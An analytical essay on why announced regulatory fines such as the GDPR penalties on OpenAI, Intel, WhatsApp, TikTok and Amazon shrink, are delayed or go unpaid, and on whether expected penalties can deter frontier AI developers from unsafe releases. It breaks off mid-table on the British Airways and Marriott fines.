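# Why announced fines shrink, and whether penalties can deter frontier AI developers

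## How an announced fine becomes a payment

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported it as the first fine over generative AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, so OpenAI now owes nothing. The court ruled that responsibility for OpenAI had passed to the Irish regulator before the Garante made its decision.

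Fines like this one are administrative penalties, meaning that a regulator, rather than a criminal court, finds that a company broke a rule and orders it to pay the state. The announcement usually makes the news, but the process that follows gets far less attention. It can take more than ten years, and the company may end up owing the full amount, a fraction of it or nothing.

This matters for AI policy because fines are among the sanctions in the new laws that cover frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. An unsafe deployment by such a company could mean releasing a model without the tests a law requires, or despite risks the company already knows about. It could also mean failing to contain a model during testing, before release.

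The Italian fine concerned personal data, a data breach and age checks, so it is only a partial guide to how a safety case would go. But a developer deciding whether to delay a model for another month of tests has the same reason to consider the sum it would probably end up paying rather than the fine announced. How large is that sum, and can fines and damages suits together make an unsafe deployment cost a frontier developer more than it earns?

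### Cap, proposal and settlement

The first number in the process is the statutory cap, the highest penalty the law allows for a violation. Legislators often set it as a share of revenue so that it grows with the company. Under the GDPR it is 4% of annual revenue, according to TechHQ's *Why did the EU issue a €225 million GDPR fine to Whatsapp?* The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), put OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023 at about €948 million, which makes the cap roughly €38 million. The fine was 1.58% of turnover, or about 40% of the cap, before OpenAI had contested anything in court. Because a cap has to leave room for the worst case, this gap shouldn't count as shrinkage.

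Next the regulator proposes an amount, and in many systems the company can respond before the fine becomes binding. The amount can fall sharply at this stage, as it did in a British case. In March 2023 hackers stole the personal data of 6.6 million people from the outsourcing company Capita. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told Capita that it provisionally intended to impose a £45 million fine. According to ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita replied with mitigating factors, including security improvements after the attack and support for the people affected. The two sides then settled at £14 million, and Capita admitted liability and gave up its right to appeal.

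Bargaining explains only part of the drop. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*, a law firm's reading of the penalty notice, breaks down the reduction. The ICO first calculated a little over £58 million for two Capita companies, more than it had originally proposed. It then cut that total by 65%, to about £20.3 million, to make it proportionate, because it was fining two companies in one group for closely linked failings, Capita's finances were a concern, and Capita had admitted liability. The settlement took off the last £6 million or so. Most of the reduction therefore came from the regulator's own judgement of what was fair, although the admission of liability makes it hard to separate that judgement cleanly from bargaining.

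Proposed fines can also go up. When the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) investigated WhatsApp, it had to show its draft decision to the other European privacy regulators, and eight of them objected. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of those regulators. The DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* recounts that the board instructed it in July 2021 to reassess and increase the fine. The DPC had first proposed €30 million to €50 million, according to Gazette.ie's *DPC hits WhatsApp with record GDPR fine* (2021), and it ultimately imposed €225 million. TechHQ reports that WhatsApp's parent company, Facebook, had set aside €77.5 million for the case, about a third of the final fine.

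Some laws let a company settle at a fixed price. Under the Italian privacy code, OpenAI could have closed its case within sixty days by paying €7.5 million, half the fine. It went to court instead, which turned out to be cheaper, before legal fees. A company that takes such a discount gives up its chance of an annulment, so the offer appeals most to companies that expect to lose.

### Decision, appeal and decision again

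A regulator formally imposes a fine in its decision, which often adds up several amounts. The Garante charged OpenAI €9 million for a linked group of violations, including the lack of a proper legal basis for training its models on personal data. It added €320,000 for OpenAI's failure to notify it of the data breach, and €5.68 million for not carrying out a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023. Itemising matters later because a court can strike out one finding and leave the others in place.

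The company then decides whether to appeal, usually against a short deadline. OpenAI had sixty days because it is a foreign company, while an Italian company would have had thirty. Courts differ on how they treat the fine during an appeal. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended OpenAI's fine on condition that the company supply a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. The court released the guarantee when it annulled the fine a year later. Such a guarantee protects the state if the company runs out of money during the appeal.

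A court that hears an appeal can uphold or annul the fine, and some courts can also change the amount. The EU's courts have a power called unlimited jurisdiction, which lets them raise or lower competition fines imposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Court of First Instance (2007), now the General Court, used this power on two members of a choline chloride cartel. It raised BASF's fine by €54,000, or 0.15%, to €35.02 million and cut UCB's by 82%, according to Willkie's *CFI Increases Fine for One Company for the First Time* (2007).

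That was the first increase the court had ever made. Four years later, Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Unlimited jurisdiction* (2011) still described the EU courts as very cautious with the power. They mostly used it to correct an unlawful fine or to confirm that the Commission had set the right amount. On that record, a company had little to fear from appealing, though it might win nothing. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Google's last appeal over its Android phone software in July 2026, leaving a fine of €4.1 billion, according to Italpress' *La Corte di Giustizia Ue conferma la maxi multa da 4,1 miliardi* (2026).

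After an annulment, the regulator may be able to issue a new decision on whatever the court left intact. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for trying to shut its rival AMD out of the market. The General Court dismissed Intel's appeal in 2014, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled a substantial part of the decision. The Commission issued a new decision in 2023, covering only the remaining conduct, with a fine of €376 million. Intel appealed again. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1129/23* (2025) reduced the fine to €237 million, sixteen years after the first announcement, with a further appeal on points of law still open.

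A new decision on OpenAI would have to come from a different country. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the regulator has the power to do so, because the conduct it discusses ended before OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland.

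A company may not have to pay a fine right away, even if it doesn't appeal. In Ireland, no company has to pay until a court has confirmed the fine. If the company doesn't appeal, the DPC itself must ask a court for that confirmation, and it can then demand the full amount within 28 days. If the company appeals, the DPC can't collect anything until the appeal is over.

### Measuring what is left

The headline penalty is the amount a regulator or court first states or imposes. The final penalty is the amount the company owes after any settlement, appeals and new decision. The retention ratio is the final penalty divided by the headline penalty. A pending fine is one under appeal that no court has yet confirmed or reduced, and it doesn't count as shrunk. The collection rate is the share of penalties owed that has been paid.

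Take an invented company with €2 billion in annual turnover, under a law with a 4% cap.

| Year | What happens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statutory cap: 4% of €2 billion | €80 million |
| 1 | The regulator announces a fine (headline penalty) | €50 million |
| 1 to 4 | The company appeals (pending fine) | still €50 million |
| 4 | A court annuls one of two findings, and the regulator decides again | €30 million |
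| 6 | A court lowers the new fine, and nobody appeals (final penalty) | €20 million |
| 7 | The company pays part of it, then goes bankrupt | €15 million |

The retention ratio is 20/50, or 40%, and the collection rate is 15/20, or 75%. Their product, 30%, is the share of the announced fine that reached the state. In year three there was no retention ratio to calculate, so entering the case as 0% or 100% would have been a guess.

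For the real cases, OpenAI's ratio is zero, provided no higher court reverses the Rome judgment. Intel's is about 22% if the 2025 amount stands. Capita's is 31% if measured from the £45 million in the provisional notice, or 100% if measured from the £14 million in the final decision. Either starting point is valid, but a table that mixes them will make some regulators look much more lenient than others for no good reason.

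### Four different ways to fall short

People who complain that fines "never get paid" tend to conflate four outcomes with quite different causes. A fine can be reduced, as in Capita's case, where the company still pays a substantial sum. It can be annulled, which leaves the company owing nothing unless a regulator can start again. It can be delayed, in which case the full amount may still fall due. Or it can be final but unpaid, perhaps because the company is insolvent or keeps its assets out of reach.

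A low collection rate can reflect pending fines rather than refusal to pay, as Irish figures show. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, as of April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines and about €20 million collected, which is half of one percent. The total has grown since then. Euronews' *Irlanda, autorità per privacy sanziona Google per 403 milioni di euro* (2026) reported another large Irish fine in September. Almost all of the uncollected money on the April list is in pending fines, which the Commission cannot collect yet. Companies had paid every fine on the list that a court had confirmed, so the collection rate for what they actually owed was 100%.

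Payment can still be delayed for years. WhatsApp was fined €225 million in August 2021 and has had the use of the money since. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided only that the company was entitled to challenge the European board's decision behind the fine, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the substance (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026).

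A reduction also doesn't prove that enforcement is weak. The General Court annulled much of the Intel decision because the Commission had not sufficiently established some of the conduct it was punishing. If Intel had paid the full €1.06 billion, the retention ratio would have been 100%, but part of the fine would have rested on unproven claims. The later cut to €237 million was a narrower adjustment. The court upheld the Commission's decision but thought the amount should take more account of how few computers were involved and of a twelve-month gap between some of the practices. There is even less reason to object when a proposed fine shrinks, because a regulator that never changes the amount after hearing a company's side probably isn't taking the response into account.

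The OpenAI annulment is harder to interpret. The Rome court accepted the first of the company's ten grounds, about which authority was responsible, and did not consider the other nine. It never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether €15 million was too much. A retention ratio of zero can therefore mean either that the company did nothing wrong or that the wrong authority imposed the fine.

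High retention ratios also need careful interpretation. The fines Ireland has collected in full include €5,000 from a credit union and €1,500 from a charity. A regulator could keep its ratio close to 100% by imposing only fines too small to be worth appealing, but such fines would have little effect on a frontier developer.

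## What a penalty must be to deter: the economic theory

A retention ratio covers only companies that a regulator has already caught and fined. A company deciding whether to break a rule must also consider the chance that it won't be caught, which can matter more than anything a court does later.

The usual economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and reprinted as Becker (1974). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting the same time and money into something else, and he used no special theory of the criminal mind. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and other factors such as the income available from legal work. Raising either the probability or the punishment reduces offences.

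Whether a larger fine or a higher chance of detection deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral company treats a one-in-five chance of losing €1 billion as equal to a certain loss of €200 million, so halving the chance and doubling the fine leaves its decision unchanged. A company that dislikes risk responds more to the size of the fine, and one that likes risk responds more to the chance of detection. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance mattered more, which in his model means that offenders like risk. Risk neutrality is a reasonable starting assumption for a large company, but less so for one that a single fine could ruin.

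### The expected penalty

Becker's calculation needs three more factors once fines shrink, arrive late or go unpaid. The expected penalty, E, is then:

E = p × F × k × c × d

Here p is the chance that a regulator detects and penalises the violation, F is the headline penalty, k is the retention ratio, c is the collection rate and d is the discount for delay. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a euro due in five years costs it 62 cents today, because 62 cents invested now will grow to a euro by then.

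Suppose a company expects a headline penalty of €1 billion if the regulator acts, and the regulator acts on one violation in five. Courts and settlements reduce the penalty by a quarter, and the company pays the rest in full, five years late.

| Factor | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Headline penalty (F) | | €1,000 million |
| Chance of a penalty (p) | 0.2 | €200 million |
| Retention ratio (k) | 0.75 | €150 million |
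| Collection rate (c) | 1 | €150 million |
| Five years' delay at 10% (d) | 0.62 | €93 million |

The company should therefore treat the threat of a €1 billion fine as a cost of about €93 million. The low chance of a penalty lowers the figure most, dividing it by five. Delay divides it by 1.6, and reductions by courts and regulators divide it by only 1.3. Without those reductions, the expected penalty would rise to €124 million. The regulator could get the same result by penalising 27 violations in every hundred instead of 20.

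A high retention ratio is therefore, on its own, a poor sign of strong enforcement. If fines and delays are the same, a regulator that penalises half of all violations and loses 60% of the money on appeal deters twice as much as one that penalises a tenth of violations and loses none of the money.

If a company earns 10% a year on its money, delaying payment of a fine for three years is worth as much to it as a 25% cut. A five-year delay isn't an extreme assumption, given how long WhatsApp has been contesting its Irish fine. A fast-growing company may earn more than 10%, and at 20% the expected penalty in the example falls to €60 million. Interest on the unpaid fine reduces the benefit of delay, as does the cost of a bank guarantee like the one the Rome court required from OpenAI.

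The probability p must be measured over the full duration of the violation. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a continuing practice in any one year, its chance over three years is about 49%. A single release that breaks a testing rule may give the regulator fewer opportunities to catch it.

### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

The required fine depends on its purpose. One possible purpose is to leave the violator with no expected profit. If the company keeps its gain g whether or not the regulator acts, the expected fine must exceed g, so p × F > g, or F > g/p. With a one-in-five chance of a penalty, the fine must be more than five times the gain. The other factors from the example raise the multiplier to about 10.7, so a violation worth €100 million calls for a headline penalty of almost €1.1 billion.

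The other target is to make the violator pay for the harm it can be expected to cause. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the basic formula in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economic literature. If a violation that causes harm h is fined with probability p, the best fine is h/p, because the average fine is then p × (h/p) = h. They trace the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Shrinkage, non-payment and delay raise the multiplier just as they do when the target is the violator's gain. Polinsky and Shavell also add the public cost of imposing the fine, since the violator causes that cost too.

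Under the harm target, a company will still break the rule when its gain exceeds the harm. Economists generally regard this as a good result, because society comes out ahead. Suppose an early release earns €300 million and causes €100 million of expected harm. An expected penalty of €100 million would not stop the release, while a penalty aimed at the gain would. Legislators who want to prohibit conduct, rather than charge for the harm it causes, need the gain target in a case like this.

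Becker pointed out that if the harm from a violation always exceeds the gain, a penalty that matches the harm and one that removes the gain both deter every violation. This would usually be true of a release with a serious chance of disaster. The smallest penalty that works is then one that removes the gain, but setting it requires the regulator to know the gain, and the company has much better information about that. If the regulator guesses slightly too low, the penalty fails completely, whereas a penalty based on a much larger harm leaves room for error.

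The harm from an unsafe release may also be uncertain when the company makes its decision. If skipping a test creates a 1% chance of a €10 billion accident, the expected harm is €100 million. The law could penalise the skipped test whether or not an accident follows, or make the company pay only after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of chemicals stored in a substandard tank, where the state can penalise the use of the tank or wait for a spill. If detection is certain and the company can pay either amount, a €100 million fine for skipping the test gives the same incentive as a €10 billion bill for the accident. Many companies couldn't pay the larger bill (the judgment-proof problem), which favours penalising the skipped test. But the harm from an actual accident is usually easier to measure than the risk created by skipping a test.

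### Why regulators can't simply multiply

Detecting violations costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that for risk-neutral offenders the cheapest policy is therefore an enormous fine imposed with a tiny probability. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should also accept an expected fine somewhat below the harm. Raising it to equal the harm would deter only a few more violators, whose gains are nearly as large as the harm they cause, so stopping them is hardly worth the cost of more inspectors. This argument is much weaker when the harm is far larger than anything a violator could gain.

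Real penalty laws don't allow enormous multipliers. With a cap of 4% of annual turnover, like the GDPR's, and the factors from the example, the expected penalty is 0.37% of turnover, or less than a day and a half of sales, even if the regulator always imposes the maximum. If fines were the only consideration, any violation worth more than that would be profitable.

Proportionality rules reduce even fines that fall below the cap. Regulators and courts ask whether a fine fits what the company did and what it can bear, as the ICO did with Capita. The 1/p multiplier, however, depends on how many other violations go undetected. At p = 0.2, a company that is caught pays for its own violation and four undetected ones. That may be sound economics, but it is hard to defend to a judge who is deciding one company's case.

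Polinsky and Shavell accept that fairness can rule out the fines that are optimal in their basic model. The state may then need to detect more violations to maintain deterrence, though they note that extra detection deters less when each fine is small.

Very high penalties can also weaken deterrence. Becker suggested that they might make judges and juries unwilling to convict, and observed that England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had the death penalty for many lesser crimes but seldom carried it out. In the formula, raising F can lower p or k, so a regulator that doubles its fines gains no deterrence if courts respond by halving them.

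Another problem arises when many different violations all carry the maximum fine. If a company already faces the full fine for releasing a model without tests, the fine gives it no further reason to avoid hiding bad results as well. Economists call the incentive to avoid the additional or more serious violation marginal deterrence, and preserving it requires lower penalties for lesser violations.

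### Anticipated cuts, managers and mistakes

Companies have lawyers who know that fines shrink, and a company that expects to pay only three quarters of a fine will weigh only three quarters of it. This is why the formula includes k. Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the probability and size of sanctions as people perceive them. A surprise reduction comes too late to change the conduct being punished, but other companies will hear about it and expect to pay less themselves. A company whose managers read about record fines but never follow the appeals could be more cautious than the amounts actually paid justify.

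Regulators can anticipate cuts too. A regulator that wants to collect €750 million and expects to lose a quarter of the fine can announce €1 billion. The retention ratio is then 75%, but the regulator still collects what it wanted. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about settlements. They argue that settlements weaken deterrence, because companies accept them only when they expect to come out better, but that the state may be able to offset this with higher sanctions. A regulator can inflate a fine only up to the cap, and a court that suspects padding may cut more. Even so, k can't be judged apart from F, because two regulators with very different retention ratios could be imposing the same final penalties.

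Some discounts barely reduce deterrence. Suppose a violator faces a one-in-five chance of a €1 billion fine, ignoring delay and appeals. If the regulator reduces the fine to €199 million for any company that reports itself, a risk-neutral violator will report, because staying silent costs €200 million on average. The expected penalty for a violation falls by only €1 million, but someone who compares the reduced fine with the usual €1 billion could easily mistake the 80% discount for leniency.

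Simple multipliers may also overstate the fine needed to deter. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* models cartels over time. A cartel lasts only while it can keep its members from breaking ranks, and fines affect whether it can. When the model includes this effect, most of the fines the European Commission had recently imposed turn out to be large enough to deter. The effect requires several conspirators, so it doesn't apply to a developer that decides alone to skip a test. Still, the result is a good reason to treat g/p as a first approximation whose accuracy depends on the kind of violation.

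The formula also treats the company as a single person. In practice, a manager may earn a bonus for an early release, while shareholders pay the fine five years later, perhaps after the manager has left. In theory, the right expected fine should lead the company to write contracts and monitor staff so that they take the risk seriously. But the company can't recover €93 million from an ordinary executive, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that prison may be justified where employees can cause far more harm than they could pay for. The objection is weaker for a founder who owns much of the company and so bears much of the fine.

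Mistakes by the regulator weaken deterrence in two ways, a result that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png. Clearing a guilty company lowers the expected cost of breaking the rule, and fining an innocent one reduces the savings from obeying it. Suppose the regulator investigates one company in five, guilty or not, and the fine is €1 billion. It wrongly clears 10% of the violators it investigates and wrongly fines 15% of the compliant companies it investigates. Breaking the rule then costs an average of €180 million in fines and obeying it costs €30 million, so a company saves only €150 million on average by complying.

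If an appeal court then annuls every wrongful fine and upholds the rest, the difference rises to €180 million, so deterrence improves even though the retention ratio falls below 100%. An annulment for lack of proof, like the one that removed much of the Intel decision, may therefore do more good than harm. Annulling a justified fine on procedural grounds does not improve deterrence in this way.

### Why appealed fines are a poor sample

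Companies choose which fines to appeal, so estimating k by applying their success rate on appeal to all fines could bias the result. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) made the classic case that disputes which reach court differ systematically from those that don't.

In the model Klerman and Lee describe in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, each dispute is a point on a line, placed by how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the defendant's position with some error. They go to court if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. A small difference in where they place the defendant can put them 34 percentage points apart on the plaintiff's chances when the conduct is close to the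 standard, but only about two points apart when it is further away. Clear cases therefore tend to settle, and close ones tend to go to court.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, when both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs' success rate at trial would approach 50% as the two sides got better at forecasting. Klerman and Lee found only modest evidence for that, but strong evidence that cases in court are not a random sample. In one study they describe, 10% of the medical malpractice claims that experts judged to involve a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Thirteenth-century English prosecutions show the reverse pattern. After judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the contested cases but only 37% of the settled ones. A study of New York injury claims found almost no selection. No standard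 correction will work, because the bias can run in either direction.

Appeals against fines also differ from the lawsuits in the model because the company alone decides whether to appeal. If an appeal suspends a €1 billion fine for five years without interest, the delay is worth about €380 million to the company at a 10% discount rate, so even a nearly hopeless appeal can save it money. For a €50,000 fine, legal fees would probably cancel out any saving. Companies therefore have reason to appeal large fines whether their arguments are strong or weak, and to accept most small ones.

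A hypothetical regulator imposes 30 fines of €100 million and 70 fines of €1 million. Companies appeal all the large fines and none of the small ones, and courts annul 12. Appeals therefore succeed 40% of the time. The courts have annulled only 12% of all fines but 39% of their total value, because the large fines make up nearly all of it. A frontier developer, which would probably face a large fine, should therefore expect a much higher chance of annulment than a small firm should, close to 40%.

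Regulators also select cases. A regulator that wants to avoid losing can pursue only the violations it is sure to prove, which raises k and lowers p. But Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's view that we can learn nothing about the law or the judges from success rates. A sharp change in the success rate of appeals at one court can still be informative, as long as the mix of fines that companies appeal has stayed roughly the same.

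### When rivals race

The gain from a violation can depend heavily on what competitors do. Suppose two developers are each considering skipping a month of required tests. Skipping them wins a developer €200 million of extra business if its rival completes the tests, but prevents the loss of customers worth €600 million if the rival skips them too. The gain is three times as large in the second case, although the product and its dangers are the same.

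Both developers skip the tests if the expected penalty is €93 million, and both run them if it is above €600 million. At €400 million, each developer runs the tests only if it believes the other is running them too. With the earlier multiplier of 10.7, the headline penalty needed to guarantee compliance is about €2.1 billion if the developers don't fear falling behind and €6.4 billion if they do. The expected harm from each release may be the same in both cases, so a fine based on harm could be high enough to deter a company working alone but too low to deter the same company in a race.

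A race could also make a company care less about fines that arrive years later, if it believes that losing now would put it out of business. But in the range where the outcome depends on whether the developers trust each other, it may be enough for a regulator to inspect both and tell each one that the other has done its tests, without imposing a bigger fine.

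## Court and collection records: data protection fines

The worked example assumed that appeals and settlements take a quarter off a fine and that the company pays the rest five years late. Ireland is a good place to check figures like these because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there and the Irish regulator, the DPC, publishes the status of every fine it has imposed under the GDPR.

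In April 2026, the Data Protection Commission listed 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion. Whether it had received the money for a fine depended almost entirely on the fine's size.

| Size of fine | Number | Collected | Under appeal | Awaiting a court's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 23 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| €1 million to €17 million | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Over €17 million | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

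A €17 million fine on Meta from March 2022 accounts for 85% of the €20 million collected. About half of the other collected fines fell on public bodies such as Tusla, the Irish child and family agency, which paid three. Public bodies don't weigh profit from a violation against the fine, so these payments are weak evidence of whether fines deter companies. Three corporate groups are contesting nearly all of the pending money: Meta, including WhatsApp and Instagram (€2.83 billion), TikTok (€875 million) and LinkedIn (€310 million).

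Some press figures understate how much the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that only €75,000 of the €785,000 in fines from 2020 had been paid, but the DPC's list shows every fine from that year as collected. The newspaper probably counted only payments received in 2020, and companies often pay later. The DPC also told the newspaper that it didn't consider any of its fines uncollectable.

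The large fines were still unpaid in September, when The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put total fines at about €4.5 billion and the amount paid at barely €20 million.

### How an Irish appeal delays payment

Section 142 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 automatically suspends payment of a fine while it is under appeal, however weak the appeal may be.

Regulators' orders to change conduct, which have led OpenAI, Meta and X to change their products, can take effect years before a fine does. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok's appeal suspended the fine but not the order, as the judge explained in the High Court's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025), so TikTok had to ask the court separately to put the order on hold. The court agreed in November 2025, subject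 to conditions, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing and privacy news site.

LinkedIn's case illustrates how long an appeal can last. A French campaign group complained about the company's targeted advertising in 2018, and the DPC imposed its €310 million fine in October 2024. In April 2026 the High Court settled only some preliminary questions about how the appeal should work. According to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*, Ms Justice Nessa Cahill held that a section 142 appeal covers the fine but not the finding that LinkedIn broke the law, which the company must challenge under a different section. She also held that the court can replace the DPC's decision on the fine with its own, and can hear evidence the DPC never saw.

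Both sides have appealed parts of that ruling directly to the Supreme Court. The court turned down the DPC's request for an early date and will probably hear the case in early 2027 (Colliander, 2026, *Linkedins 3,5 miljardersböter prövas direkt i högsta instans*). It will decide only the preliminary questions, and the High Court will still have to decide whether LinkedIn owes the money.

Suppose LinkedIn pays the full €310 million in 2028, ten years after the complaint. If it earns 10% a year on its money and owes no interest, the fine costs it the equivalent of €120 million in 2018. This reduction is bigger than many companies win in court, yet the retention ratio would still be 100%. At least for a company that weighs the fine when it decides whether to break the rule, the five-year delay in the earlier example looks short.

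WhatsApp's dispute over its €225 million fine has delayed other cases. The DPC told The Irish Times that many of its fines depended on the outcome. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the European board's decision, which may help Irish courts proceed. But the ruling also gives companies a second court in which to contest a fine that the board has influenced, as it did Meta's record €1.2 billion penalty over data transfers to the United States.

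In June 2026 the High Court ruled on one large appeal, brought by TikTok. It upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had failed to show that the data it sent to China was adequately protected, and had not told users that China was a destination. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains that the court rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds of appeal. But the court found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer security measures made no difference, so it told the DPC to reconsider its corrective orders.

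Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the fine remained in place after that ruling, but thought the suspension order mattered more to TikTok commercially. The High Court dealt with the fine in a separate judgment on 30 June (Mulcahy, 2026, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*). The calculations below use the DPC's April list, which counts the €530 million fine as pending.

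A company's accounts can suggest what it expects to pay. TikTok's Irish arm has set aside more than €900 million for legal matters, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026). Its two Irish fines total €875 million. Accounting rules generally require a provision when a payment is probable, so TikTok may expect to pay much of what it is contesting. The provision could also cover other disputes.

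### The claim that 40% of fines are annulled or contested

European regulators had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by May 2026. In a widely quoted estimate, the cyber risk advisory firm Alliance Risk calculated that €2.8 billion of this, or nearly 40%, was either annulled or under challenge. PPC Land lists the six fines behind the estimate. Amazon's €746 million fine and OpenAI's €15 million fine were annulled. The other four are Irish fines under challenge, three on Meta and one on TikTok, worth €2.09 billion together.

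The DPC's list has eight more pending fines, worth €1.93 billion in total. They include LinkedIn's fine, €405 million for Instagram, and €390 million for Meta's Facebook and Instagram services. Adding them changes the estimate considerably.

| | Alliance Risk's count | With every pending Irish fine |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | €0.76 billion | €0.76 billion |
| Pending | €2.09 billion | €4.02 billion |
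| Total | €2.85 billion | €4.78 billion |
| Share of €7.1 billion | 40% | 67% |

The true share is uncertain because nobody keeps an official total of GDPR fines. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker*, a public database run by the law firm CMS, puts the total at €6.31 billion. The share is 76% if that total still includes the two annulled fines, and 68% if CMS has removed them and they have to be added back. Both figures leave out fines under appeal in other countries. Including them would raise the share, while court decisions since April could lower it.

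Annulled and pending fines also need separate percentages. The two annulled fines make up 11% of the €7.1 billion, and pending Irish fines make up 57%. Alliance Risk said large companies had learned to exploit "structural weaknesses" in the GDPR, but a pending fine isn't evidence of that until a court rules on it.

Courts have annulled a quarter of the roughly €3.1 billion in fines, excluding the Irish ones still pending. The Amazon fine makes up almost all of the annulled amount, so the proportion depends heavily on a single case. That loss is not final, because the regulator in Luxembourg can still fine Amazon again.

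### Amazon: a fine without a finding of fault

Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, mainly for using people's data without their permission to target advertising. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025. A year later, the Administrative Court annulled it on appeal and sent the case back.

The problem was fault, because under the GDPR a regulator can fine a company only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice confirmed this in two judgments of December 2023, one about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. The regulator has to consider whether the company was at fault, but the test isn't especially demanding. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the company's managers were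 involved.

The CNPD hadn't done so. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) reports that it had also imposed the fine almost automatically, without examining other sanctions. The court still agreed with the CNPD on the main point, that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its advertising practices.

It is hard to blame the CNPD entirely, because it issued the fine more than two years before the Court of Justice clarified the rule, and the law changed during the long appeal. The CNPD may now be able to show that Amazon was negligent, because a company with Amazon's legal resources would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known the rules. But by January 2026 Amazon had started asking users for consent instead, so any new penalty would be for conduct that had ended.

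The annulment of Amazon's fine is weak evidence that fines decided under the clarified rule on fault will fail in the same way, because regulators can avoid the mistake by including a few pages on fault in every decision. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for fines on developers of general-purpose models.

### OpenAI: a fine from the wrong authority

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases about cross-border handling of personal data and consults the other regulators. Companies with no EU establishment don't get this benefit, so any national regulator can pursue them.

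OpenAI gained a recognised EU establishment while the Garante was investigating it. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante issued its €15 million fine almost nine months later, in November 2024.

The Garante argued that the one-stop-shop didn't cover violations that had ended before the February recognition. It sent the Irish regulator its documents on continuing violations and kept the rest. The Rome court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator when a company gains a main establishment in the EU. The opinion describes this issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, which the court took to mean that finished ones could be covered too.

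The court also saw a practical problem with making the choice of authority depend on whether a violation was continuing, because a judge would have to examine the violation before knowing who had the power to investigate it. None of the exceptions, such as those for purely local cases and urgent measures, applied. ADVANT Nctm notes that other national regulators had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The court nevertheless split the legal costs between the two sides because the questions were new.

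Italian law allows only one further appeal in such a case, to the Court of Cassation on points of law. If the annulment stands, a company without an EU base can take a case away from a national regulator by opening a base in the EU and having it recognised before the final decision. The choice of country also affects the cost of delay. In Ireland, OpenAI wouldn't have needed the guarantee that the Rome court required.

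This route is now less useful to developers that already have a recognised base. They can't change regulators in the same way unless they move, and a fine from the right authority won't fail on this ground.

### British Airways and Marriott: cuts before the decision

Some of the best-known reductions happened before any court was involved. In July 2019 the UK's ICO announced it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million. Hackers had stolen data on more than 400,000 people from British Airways, and had spent years inside a reservation system that Marriott acquired by buying another hotel chain. In October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million.

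The ICO's penalty notices show that the pandemic accounted for a small part of the cuts, though many people attributed them to its effect on airlines and hotels.

| | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Intended fine, 2019 | £183 million | £99 million |
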